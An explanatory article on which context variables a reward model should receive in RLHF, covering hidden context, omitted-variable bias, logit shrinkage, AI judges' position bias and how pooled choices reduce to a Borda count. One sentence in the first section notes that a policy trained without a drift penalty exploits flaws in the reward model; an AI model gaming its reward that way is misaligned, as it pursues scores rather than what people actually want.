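# Which context variables a reward model should see when learning human preferences

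## What a reward model sees and what it is asked to learn

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses by how much people would prefer them. Chatbot developers train it on comparisons in which a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices, the model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response people pick. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot itself. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

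A context variable is anything other than the prompt and the candidate responses that affects which response a person chooses, such as who is choosing, what came earlier in the conversation, where the response will be used and when the choice takes place. Developers have to decide which context variables the reward model receives as inputs, and different decisions produce different rewards from the same choices.

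### From choices to scores

The usual pipeline, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has three stages. First, developers take a language model that has learned to predict the next word of a text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact there is no single correct one. Most people find it far easier to say which of two answers is better, so in the second stage annotators compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to their choices. In the third, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

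Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with many language models. A person asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a current source. The person preferred the second answer. For training, the question becomes the prompt $x$, the second answer becomes the preferred response $y_w$, and the first becomes the rejected response $y_l$.

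The step from choices to scores rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a reward $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \text{where } \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

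The log-odds of the choice therefore equal the difference in reward. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, a response that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ over the dataset. A comparison adds 0.05 to the loss if the model puts the preferred response 3 points ahead, and 3.05 if it puts it 3 points behind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this is the binary logit familiar to economists, and warns that the fit approximates human preferences and not some true reward, which nobody observes.

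In practice, the reward model is a modified language model. Nathan Lambert describes the common design in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF. The network reads the prompt and one response, and an added final layer turns its internal representation at the last token into a single number. Although training requires pairs of responses, the model can score a single response on its own.

A reward model's score has no meaning on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which describes Bradley-Terry training as the dominant current practice, stresses that only differences between scores predict anything. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to all the rewards leaves the predicted choices unchanged. So does a context variable that raises both responses' scores equally, such as the mood of a cheerful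 annotator who likes everything a little more. A variable matters when it changes the difference between the scores. For instance, the best degree of conciseness differs between a summary and a piece of creative writing, so the type of task can decide which of two responses is preferred.

In the third stage the language model, or policy $\pi$, writes responses to a stock of prompts and learns to write those that score well:

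$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalises drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the policy tends to find responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. Some developers use the scores more simply, to pick the best of several responses as further training data. Others have moved to language models that write out a critique, or to explicit checklists of criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) traces this shift. A checklist still has to suit somebody's purpose, so the problem of context applies to these designs too.

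### What the record leaves out

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's notation, the standard training record consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which one won. It doesn't include who chose, what instructions they had, what use they had in mind, or the date. In the question about South Africa, for example, the rejected answer had once been correct, because Zuma held office until February 2018. Without a date, we can't tell from the record whether the winning answer won because it was right or because it politely advised checking.

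Public datasets vary widely in how much more they keep. LMSYS (2023), the group behind the voting site Chatbot Arena, released 33,000 conversations with an anonymised user ID, a language tag and a timestamp for each vote. When the site's successor, LMArena (2025), released 140,000 more, its list of key fields included a session ID and the vote's position in the session, but no user ID. MultiPref keeps much more than either. As *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it, four annotators judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and the data include how strongly each annotator preferred the winner and how long the judgment took. According to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), PRISM and a newer dataset called Community Alignment include extensive information about their participants, who also wrote the prompts they judged.

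Instructions are the item least often available. Companies and their data vendors agree on detailed guidance for annotators that outsiders normally never see, Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of the same course. OpenAI's guidance for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was a rare exception, with pages on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that annotators for Community Alignment were asked to follow their own opinion and no external rubric. Labels from the two projects look the same, even though the annotators were answering different questions.

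Recording a context variable in the dataset doesn't help unless the reward model receives it as an input, and standard training pools everyone's choices anonymously. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's notation, a person's utility is $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is what the model can observe and $z$ is what it cannot, but the learned reward can depend only on $a$. The hidden variable $z$ can be the annotator's identity, the date, the objective the annotator was pursuing, or a brief lapse of attention.

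A student asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One draft covers nutrition and the history of the topping, and the other covers sales and the restaurant trade. The first is better if the student is finishing a project for a nutrition class, but the second is better if the student is entering a business competition. This example comes from *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024), which used GPT-4 Turbo to generate thousands of such reversals. In a small check, people who knew the situation agreed with the intended preference at least 95% of the time. Reward models given only the prompt and the drafts got about half the cases right, which was unavoidable because the data includes each pair of drafts with the preference going both ways.

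Most real requests are less evenly balanced, but annotators still disagree often. Pitis and colleagues cite earlier work in which two annotators agreed on only about 65% of choices between two options, where chance would give 50%. They attribute much of the disagreement to unstated context, which each annotator fills in differently. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators choosing among four options all agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% by chance.

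We can't tell from an agreement rate alone how much of the disagreement comes from context and how much from noise. Suppose the choices on every pair split 77 to 23. Two random choices will then match about 65% of the time ($0.77^2 + 0.23^2 \approx 0.65$). It could be that everyone shares one preference but picks the other response by mistake 23% of the time, or that 23% of people firmly prefer the other response and nobody makes mistakes. Asking the same people again helps to separate the two, since in the first case they would match their own earlier choices only 65% of the time and in the second they always would.

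*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones. This suggests a lot of noise, or context that had changed within three days. Subtracting one figure from the other would be rash, though, because the tasks differ, ten people are few, and participants could also answer "about the same", so switching from a preference to a tie counted as a mismatch.

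### Predicting choices and estimating a reward

A reward model can predict choices well and still be wrong about what its designer wants to know. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose assistant helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else.

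Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, and for them the response with the grant information is worth 1 point less than the alternative. For the other 20%, it is worth 10 points more. If each group chooses as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the first picks the grant response 27% of the time and the second practically always, so it wins 41.5% of the pooled comparisons. A reward model that isn't given income and matches this percentage exactly must score the grant response 0.34 below the alternative. No model without further information could predict the next anonymous customer's choice better. But the grant response is worth $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = 1.2$ points more on average, so the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

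The target reward is the quantity the designer wants the model to estimate. Liu and colleagues count the choice of target among the central statistical problems of RLHF, and list as candidates an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a single person's utility and a robust aggregate. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses the population's average utility and defends this choice with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under the theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. The average also requires a common unit for different people's preferences. Bradley-Terry data do not supply one, because a person who chooses consistently may care a great deal or may simply be paying attention.

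Which inputs a reward model should see depends on what it is meant to learn. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that people may systematically favour whichever response appears on the left of the screen. A model meant only to forecast votes should see the position, since this will improve the forecast, but if the goal is to learn which response is better, the position's influence has to be removed from the score. Annotator identity is less clear-cut, because it belongs in a reward meant for one person but has to be removed from a reward meant for the population. Accuracy on held-out choices, the usual measure of reward models, improves when a model uses these two variables, whether or not they belong in the score.

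### Conditioning, averaging out and withholding

A designer can treat a context variable in three ways. One is conditioning, which means giving the variable to the reward model as an input both in training and when the model scores responses, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y,z)$. In the grant example, a model conditioned on income scores the grant response at −1 for one student and +10 for another, relative to the alternative. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* conditions on a user's stored memories. Its model predicted clear preferences with 72.8% accuracy, against 59.6% for a language model that judged without training on the participants' choices. Both models could read the memories, so the comparison does not show how much the memories themselves helped. The gain may come largely from learning how people want their memories used.

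Averaging out keeps the variable in training but removes it from the final score. Pitis and colleagues write the calculation as a weighted sum over possible contexts:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, r(x,y,z)$$

With the customer shares as weights, the grant response scores 1.2 higher. The company chooses these weights, and if it wanted to serve all American students, not just its present customers, it would use different shares and get a different reward. For some variables it makes more sense to fix one value than to average. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability $\beta$ and multiply the reward gap by it, so that the models treat careless annotators' choices as closer to random. After training, the developer scores responses with $r$ and ignores $\beta$. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies a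 related idea to superficial features of the responses, and estimates what the rewards would be if the responses did not differ in those features.

Withholding means that the reward model never receives the variable, in training or afterwards. Any variable missing from the record is withheld by default. Withholding differs from averaging out, though the two are easy to confuse because neither final score takes the variable as an input. The grant response scores −0.34 under one and +1.2 under the other. The withheld variable still influenced the choices, and training combines its effects by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this rule amounts to the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others on average.

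Much of the context that helps a reward model in training is unavailable when it scores responses. During reinforcement learning, the prompts come from a dataset and the language model writes the answers. No annotator is present, so there is no annotator ID, time spent on the judgment or strength of preference to enter. A new user of the finished chatbot has no annotator ID either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave their experimental models each user's objective as an explicit label, but acknowledge that real systems usually cannot observe it. They suggest asking people for their reasons or inferring the objective from demographics and past interactions, which would replace the label with a guess.

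Other variables are available but unwanted. Nobody wants a chatbot to write for a distracted annotator, even if distraction explains many of the labels. Income is a harder case because it affects which advice is useful, but students may not want to disclose it and a company may not want its advice to depend on it. The company can instead average out income by asking consenting annotators about theirs, training with the answers, and weighting the two income groups as it sees fit. The assistant then never has to ask students about their parents' income.

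## How a missing variable biases a reward learned from comparisons

Economists and statisticians worked out how a missing variable affects an estimate long before reward models existed. Omitted-variable bias is the error in an estimated effect that comes from leaving out a variable that also affects the outcome. The formula is simplest for ratings of single responses, so we start there and then move to comparisons.

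### The linear formula

Suppose annotators rate responses from 0 to 10, and a developer wants to know how technical jargon affects the rating. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the response contains jargon and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the annotator is an expert in the subject. The ratings follow

$$y = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects everything else. The developer doesn't know who the experts are, and has to regress the ratings on jargon alone. But experts may rate more of the jargon than other people do. We can write that association as a regression of its own:

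$$x_2 = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x_1 + v$$

Here $v$ is the part of $x_2$ that has nothing to do with $x_1$. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$y = (\alpha + \beta_2\gamma_0) + (\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma_1)\,x_1 + (\beta_2 v + \varepsilon)$$

The developer's coefficient on jargon is therefore $\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma_1$, the true effect plus the omitted variable's effect times its association with jargon. Econometricians call the developer's regression "short" and the full one "long".

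Suppose jargon lowers every annotator's rating of a response by half a point, so $\beta_1 = -0.5$, and experts rate every response 2 points higher than non-experts do, so $\beta_2 = 2$. Experts rate 80% of the responses with jargon and 30% of those without, which makes $\gamma_1 = 0.5$. The short regression then estimates the effect of jargon as $-0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = +0.5$. Jargon seems to improve responses even though every annotator dislikes it. Collecting more ratings would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

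The bias disappears if either $\beta_2$ or $\gamma_1$ is zero, so a hidden variable causes bias only if it both affects the ratings and correlates with jargon. In preference data, a confounder is a variable that influences both which responses people compare and which one they prefer.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to flexible models like those used in machine learning. The bias still depends on how much the hidden variable would add to explaining the outcome and the treatment (here, the jargon), and on whether the errors from omitting it in each case are correlated. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden variable $U$ follows a bell curve around zero, the treatment equals $U^2$, and $U$ itself is added to the outcome. $U$ completely determines the treatment and accounts for all of the outcome that the treatment leaves unexplained, yet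 omitting it causes no bias, because $U$ and $U^2$ are uncorrelated.

Their result also lets a developer calculate a limit on the bias without observing the hidden variable. Suppose expertise could explain at most 10% of the remaining variation in ratings and at most 10% of the variation in jargon. The bias is then at most $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1/0.9} \approx 0.105$ times the standard deviation of ratings divided by that of jargon. If those standard deviations are 2 points and 0.5, the limit is 0.42 points. The theory covers effects on averages, including the average share of votes that a response wins. A Bradley-Terry reward is a log-odds, so the same limit doesn't apply to it directly.

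### What cancels in a comparison

In a comparison the experts' generosity would do no harm, because anything that raises both responses' scores equally cancels. To see what remains, suppose a person in context $z$ values response $a$ at

$$u(a,z) = \theta x_a + \delta z + \kappa z x_a$$

where $x_a$ is some feature of the response. The choice between $a$ and $b$ depends on

$$u(a,z) - u(b,z) = (\theta + \kappa z)(x_a - x_b)$$

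The term $\delta z$ drops out of the comparison. Choice Modelling Academy's training slides, *Day 1 Session 2 D Formulating utility functions* (2025), explain that a decision-maker's characteristics take the same value for every alternative, so they can enter the model only as interactions. For example, a shopper's income doesn't favour one product over another by itself, but it changes how much the price difference matters.

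$\delta z$ cancels only when the same person judges both responses under the same conditions. If a developer builds pairs from separate ratings, one from a generous annotator and the other from a strict one, $\delta z$ no longer cancels.

The interaction term $\kappa z$ does not cancel when two responses are compared, and most context variables affect preferences through such a term. For instance, experts and novices want different amounts of jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that features of the prompt rarely have a purely additive effect, which is why a reward model needs to see the prompt.

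Context can also enter through the choice process. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + b\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that the person would report after careful thought. The multiplier $b$ measures how much of this difference gets through to the choice, and falls towards zero for someone who is tired or has no time to check the facts. The term $\eta$ is a push towards one response regardless of merit, for instance because it stands on the left. It doesn't cancel, since only one of the two responses can be on the left. An omitted variable can therefore distort a learned reward in three places: through $\Delta$ if it changes what people want, through $b$ if it changes how noisy their choices are, and through $\eta$ if it favours one side.

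### Experts, novices and jargon

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the example of medical expertise to show how confounding arises. In many systems, the people who judge the responses also write the prompts. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like those answers. Expertise then influences both which responses people compare and which they choose.

Some invented numbers make the size of the problem clear. Suppose experts value jargon at +1 and novices value it at −1, in units of log-odds, and each group makes up half the population. Because of what they ask about, experts supply 80% of the comparisons in which one response has jargon and the other doesn't. Experts choose the jargon 73% of the time and novices 27%, so the pooled share is

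$$0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.269 = 0.639$$

A reward model without a variable for expertise learns a value for jargon equal to the log-odds of this share, about +0.57, even though the population's average value is 0 and the novices' value is −1. A chatbot trained on the learned reward will add jargon to its answers for everyone, including the half of its users who prefer answers without it.

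The linear formula gets close to this figure. The novices' value of −1 corresponds to $\beta_1$, being an expert adds 2, and experts make up 0.8 of the relevant comparisons, so the formula gives $-1 + 2 \times 0.8 = +0.6$. If experts made up 0.5, as they do in the population, it would give 0, so the bias comes entirely from their overrepresentation in those comparisons.

If the developer assigned prompts and responses at random, experts and novices would each judge half of these comparisons, and the learned reward would be 0. Such randomised assignment, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the gold standard, removes the confounding but not the disagreement between experts and novices. A reward of 0 is correct for the population average but wrong by 1 for every expert and every novice.

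A developer who can't randomise but knows who the experts are could count each novice comparison four times as heavily, which would bring the pooled share back to 50%. The developer could also fit a separate value for each group, which would recover +1 and −1 if novices have judged enough comparisons involving jargon. Neither method works if the dataset doesn't record expertise.

### Shrinkage without a confounder

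The linear formula gave +0.6 for jargon, and the Bradley-Terry fit gave +0.57. The small gap comes from a second bias, a form of attenuation, which shrinks estimated effects towards zero. This bias doesn't occur in linear regression, and it can be much larger than in this example.

If half the annotators favour tables by 2 points of log-odds and half favour prose by 2, a response that uses a table wins 50% of the votes against one that uses prose. If adding a source citation to the table response raises its value by 1 for every annotator, those who like tables choose it 95% of the time instead of 88%, and those who like prose choose it 27% of the time instead of 12%. Its pooled share rises from 50% to 61%, which corresponds to a log-odds of 0.45. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes therefore learns less than half of the citation's value.

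The bias here arises because the S-shaped curve $\sigma$ flattens out at both ends. It does not come from confounding, since the same annotators judge the response with and without the citation. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the share of a mixed population that chooses a response is the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over its members, which is not the same as $\sigma$ of the average $\Delta$. Even if the Bradley-Terry model describes every person exactly, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe them all together.

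The sociologist Carina Mood derived a formula for the size of the effect. In the paper, Mood, in *Logistic Regression*, treats a binary choice as the visible result of a continuous advantage $y^*$:

$$y^* = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

The person chooses the first response if $y^*$ is above zero and the second if it isn't. The error $\varepsilon$ follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$. The model has to fix this variance in advance, because votes don't reveal the units of $y^*$. If the developer omits $x_2$, the part of it that $x_1$ doesn't predict joins the error, and the true error variance rises to $3.29 + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(v)$. The model goes on assuming 3.29. It can do this only by measuring $y^*$ in larger units, and every coefficient comes out smaller:

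$$b_1 = (\beta_1 + \beta_2\gamma_1)\,\frac{\sqrt{3.29}}{\sqrt{3.29 + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(v)}}$$

The bracket is the linear formula again, and the fraction shrinks it. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unrelated, $\gamma_1$ is zero and the bracket reduces to the true effect, but the fraction is still below 1, so the omitted variable can only make the effect look too small.

Mood simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 observations each to check the formula. The two variables were uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, and the true effect of $x_1$ was always 1.

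| Effect of the omitted variable | Estimated effect of $x_1$ without it | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

With $x_2$ in the model, the estimate was 1.00 every time. The formula slightly understates the shrinkage because the larger error no longer exactly follows the logistic distribution that the model assumes. Real preference data leave out many variables at once, and each omitted variable adds to the error variance.

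*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shrinkage in comparisons made by AI judges, which are language models that choose between two responses in place of a human annotator. Many of these judges favour whichever response comes first. Let $D$ be how often a judge picks the first of two equally good responses minus how often it picks the second. If the statistical model leaves out position, the judge's estimated sensitivity to quality is about $1 - D^2$ times its true value when the responses are close in quality. A judge that picks the first response 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36% of the true value.

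This happens even if each pair appears equally often in both orders. Balancing the orders cancels the push towards the first slot on average, just as the table-lovers and prose-lovers cancelled out above, but the averaged choices still depend too weakly on quality. When the orders are not balanced, both biases can act together. In a calculated example, the better response comes first in only 40% of comparisons and the position effect is as large as the sensitivity. The fit without position then gives a sensitivity of 0.528 instead of the true value of 1.

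The prediction held for real judgments. The researchers estimated position effects on one set of questions and sensitivities on another, with and without a correction for position. The correction raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15 judges for which the two estimates could be compared. Llama-4-Scout's, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.67. The logarithms of the observed and predicted shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99. The judges' true sensitivities are unknown, so the test can't confirm the corrected estimates, but it does show that leaving out position shifts the estimates by the predicted amount.

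The shrinkage also makes it harder to detect confounders by adding a variable and checking whether the other effects change. In another of Mood's simulations, IQ and sex both affect whether a student goes to university, but are uncorrelated with each other. The coefficient on IQ is 0.80 without sex in the model and 0.99 with it. In linear regression, a change of that size would suggest that sex had been confounding the effect of IQ. In a logit model, it can arise just because the model now explains more of the outcome. For the same reason, a reward model's scores can spread further apart once it takes the annotator's identity as an input, even if identity was not a confounder.

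### The case for not worrying

Some econometricians think people make too much of this shrinkage. Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, argues that most analysts want to know how much a variable changes the probability of the outcome, rather than its coefficient, and that the omission barely changes this effect.

In the example of the table and the citation, the citation raises the table's share of votes by 7 percentage points among people who like tables and by 15 points among those who like prose. The average is 11 points, which matches the rise in the pooled share from 50% to 61%, so a developer who doesn't know about the two groups still gets the average effect on votes right.

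Mood (2017), in a second paper titled *Logistic regression*, explains the general mechanism. The effect of $x_1$ on one person's probability $p$ is $\beta_1\,p(1-p)$, and $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p$ is one half. A model without $x_2$ predicts less well, so its predictions stay closer to one half, where this factor is larger. The smaller coefficient and the larger factor must approximately offset each other, because the models with and without $x_2$ are fitted to the same observed share of choices at each value of $x_1$.

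The probit model is like logit but uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. For probit, the econometrician Jeffrey Wooldridge proved that the two changes offset exactly if the omitted variable is normally distributed and unrelated to the included ones. His *Unobserved Heterogeneity and Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2005) treats these average effects as the main target of estimation, so the standard warning about attenuation matters much less.

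No such proof exists for logit, so Cramer ran simulations. Omitting a variable with as much influence as the included one lowered the included variable's coefficient from 1.00 to 0.66 but left its average effect on the probability unchanged at 0.129. Omitting a variable with only two values, such as membership of one of two camps, lowered the coefficient to 0.61 and left the average effect unchanged at 0.121. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2007), the version published two years later, reaches the same conclusion.

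Mood notes that if the omitted variable is unrelated to the included ones, we can also still tell whether an effect is positive or negative and which of two effects in the same model is larger. This is reassuring for reward models because many of their uses depend only on the order of the scores. A developer who generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will choose the same response if all the scores shrink by a third.

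None of this helps with confounding. In the jargon example, the effect on votes is as wrong as the log-odds, because the pooled share of 64% is a poor estimate of the 50% that the whole population would give. The reply also holds only if the shrinkage is the same everywhere, and comparisons give a particular reason to doubt that. Disagreement about tables adds hidden variation when a table is compared with prose but not when both responses use tables, so the same citation will seem to be worth 0.45 in a table-prose pair and 1 in a table-table pair.

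Xing shows that uneven shrinkage can put responses in the wrong order. Suppose that responses A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so B wins 88% of their comparisons. A's merits are harder to notice, so A wins only 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The majority prefers the better response in every pair, but if all three pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. If annotators gave every pair the same attention, all the gaps would shrink by the same proportion and A would still rank first.

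We know less about how often this happens in practice. Xing tested 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models and found that no single score per model could fully account for them ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. The votes also mix many prompts and voters, so the cause might be differences in attention, taste or what people asked. Any of these would be a missing variable, but we can't tell which one from these data.

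### When the size of the reward matters

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the reward as well as its order, because developers trade the reward off against the penalty for drift. Shirali and colleagues give the standard solution to this trade-off, which in the notation of the previous section is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

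Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by $\exp(\Delta/\tau)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in their learned rewards. With a penalty as weak as $\tau = 0.1$, the mistaken +0.57 for jargon multiplies the odds of a response with jargon against one without it by about 300. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow this way during policy training.

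If the whole reward shrinks by the same factor, the effect is the same as strengthening the penalty, and the developer can undo it by lowering $\tau$. Most developers tune $\tau$ by trial and error, so they may correct for uniform shrinkage without noticing it.

A single $\tau$ can't correct for shrinkage that differs between topics. For example, everyone might value a citation at 1 on two topics. If annotators agree about everything else on the first topic, the learned value of the citation is also 1. If they split over tables and prose on the second, as before, the learned value is 0.45. With $\tau$ set to 0.5, a model that starts out writing the cited and uncited versions equally often will, after training, cite its source 88% of the time on the first topic and 71% on the second. It cites less often on the second topic because annotators disagreed about tables and prose, even though they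 all wanted citations equally on both. This suggests that training improves a chatbot less on topics where annotators have more hidden disagreements, but this is an inference from the two formulas, and no one has measured it in a deployed chatbot.

There is some evidence against this inference. If hidden disagreement reliably shrank the learned gaps, a reward model should give smaller gaps to pairs that divide annotators than to pairs on which they agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that standard Bradley-Terry reward models gave both kinds of pair similar distributions of reward. The formulas describe a model that has matched the true share of votes for every pair, and a neural network trained on a limited number of labels may not come close to that. The danger may instead be that such a network learns a confident preference where people are divided.

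Differences in scale also matter when developers combine scores. Suppose a company adds the scores from two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety. If annotators have more hidden disagreements about safety, the safety scores will be more compressed, and safety will count for less in the total than the company intended. This follows from the warning in Mood's paper that logit coefficients from different groups or samples are not directly comparable, since the amount of unobserved variation can differ between them.

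A similar problem arose when *OSCAR* combined the verdicts of several AI judges. In one dataset, a model that estimated each judge's sensitivity but ignored position ranked Claude v1 above GPT-4. Including position put GPT-4 first, which agreed with the ranking from 1,689 human votes. This is thin evidence about rankings in general, because only six chatbots were ranked and only the top two changed places. The effect on the judges was more widespread. On three of four datasets, correcting for position changed which three judges a developer would drop as the least sensitive.

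A small reward gap is hard to interpret for the same reason. It can mean that two responses are about equally good, that they differ in a way people didn't notice, or that strong preferences on both sides cancelled out. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the size of a difference from the attention people paid to it, however many choices there are. Other records, such as response times, can help. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, a single choice carried almost no information about how large the difference was. Response time carried more. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a slow answer about an essay may just mean that the essay was long.

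Collecting several labels for each pair is a more direct way to detect disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* proposes reward models that learn from every annotator's label and predict a mean and a variance for each response instead of a single score. The variance lets the model distinguish a response that annotators disagree about from one that they all find mediocre, even if the model has no information about who held which view.

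## What a reward model learns when different people's choices are pooled

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when annotators want different things, standard training combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting method.

### The Borda count theorem

In a Borda election, voters rank all the candidates, and on each ballot a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Pairwise comparisons yield the same totals, because a candidate ranked above three rivals would also win three head-to-head votes from that voter. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses, the Borda count of response $a$ is

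$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that $a$ wins against $b$ in the pooled data.

Under the theorem, Bradley-Terry training scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Its main step is short. Training keeps adjusting a response's score until the wins that the model predicts for it match its wins in the data:

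$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

A higher score means more predicted wins, so if $a$ wins more often than $b$ in total, both responses' equations can hold only if $a$ has the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, if people choose without error, the Borda count doesn't reflect how strongly they prefer one response to another. It converts each person's utility for a response into a percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles across people. A person's favourite response gets the top percentile whether it is slightly better than the runner-up or the only useful one.

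Shirali and colleagues proved a version of the theorem for people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Such choices do reflect how strongly someone prefers a response, but once they pick it nearly every time, a stronger preference barely changes their choices.

### Where the ranking departs from average utility

A milder version of the college-grant example shows the levelling off. Suppose the grant information is worth −0.6 to the 80% of customers with high incomes and +4 to the other 20%, relative to the alternative. (Siththaranjan and colleagues give only the 80%, so these utilities are invented.) Average utility favours the grant response:

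$$0.8 \times (-0.6) + 0.2 \times 4 = +0.32$$

High-income students choose it 35.4% of the time and low-income students 98.2%, so its pooled share is

$$0.8 \times 0.354 + 0.2 \times 0.982 = 0.480$$

The learned value is the log-odds of this share, about −0.08. A larger benefit to the low-income students would not change the ranking. Even if they chose the grant response every time, its share would reach only 48.3%, and the learned value would still be below zero.

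The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context acts as the same kind of random noise on every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility for $a$ as the average utility plus a deviation $\epsilon(a)$. The two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution for each, and meet a mild technical condition that normal and uniform noise both satisfy. Random annotator error of a similar size on every response fits this description. Differences in income don't fit it, because income greatly changes the value of the grant response and hardly affects most others. People commonly disagree more about some responses than others, so developers should not count on the deviations having the same distribution.

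The rankings can also differ when the majority is right about every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Average share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

In each pair, a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, but training ranks B first because B beats C by so much. A developer who has the vote shares could apply a different rule, such as Copeland's, which counts how many rivals a response beats by a majority and would rank A first. With only two responses, as in the grant example, training and Copeland's rule both rank the majority's choice first.

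No algorithm can always recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. If every customer valued the grant information at −0.08, the company would see the same 48% of votes for it, but the alternative would now have the higher average utility. The company could not tell the two situations apart by collecting more votes on this pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result for people who choose without error, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous model of noisy choice, including Bradley-Terry.

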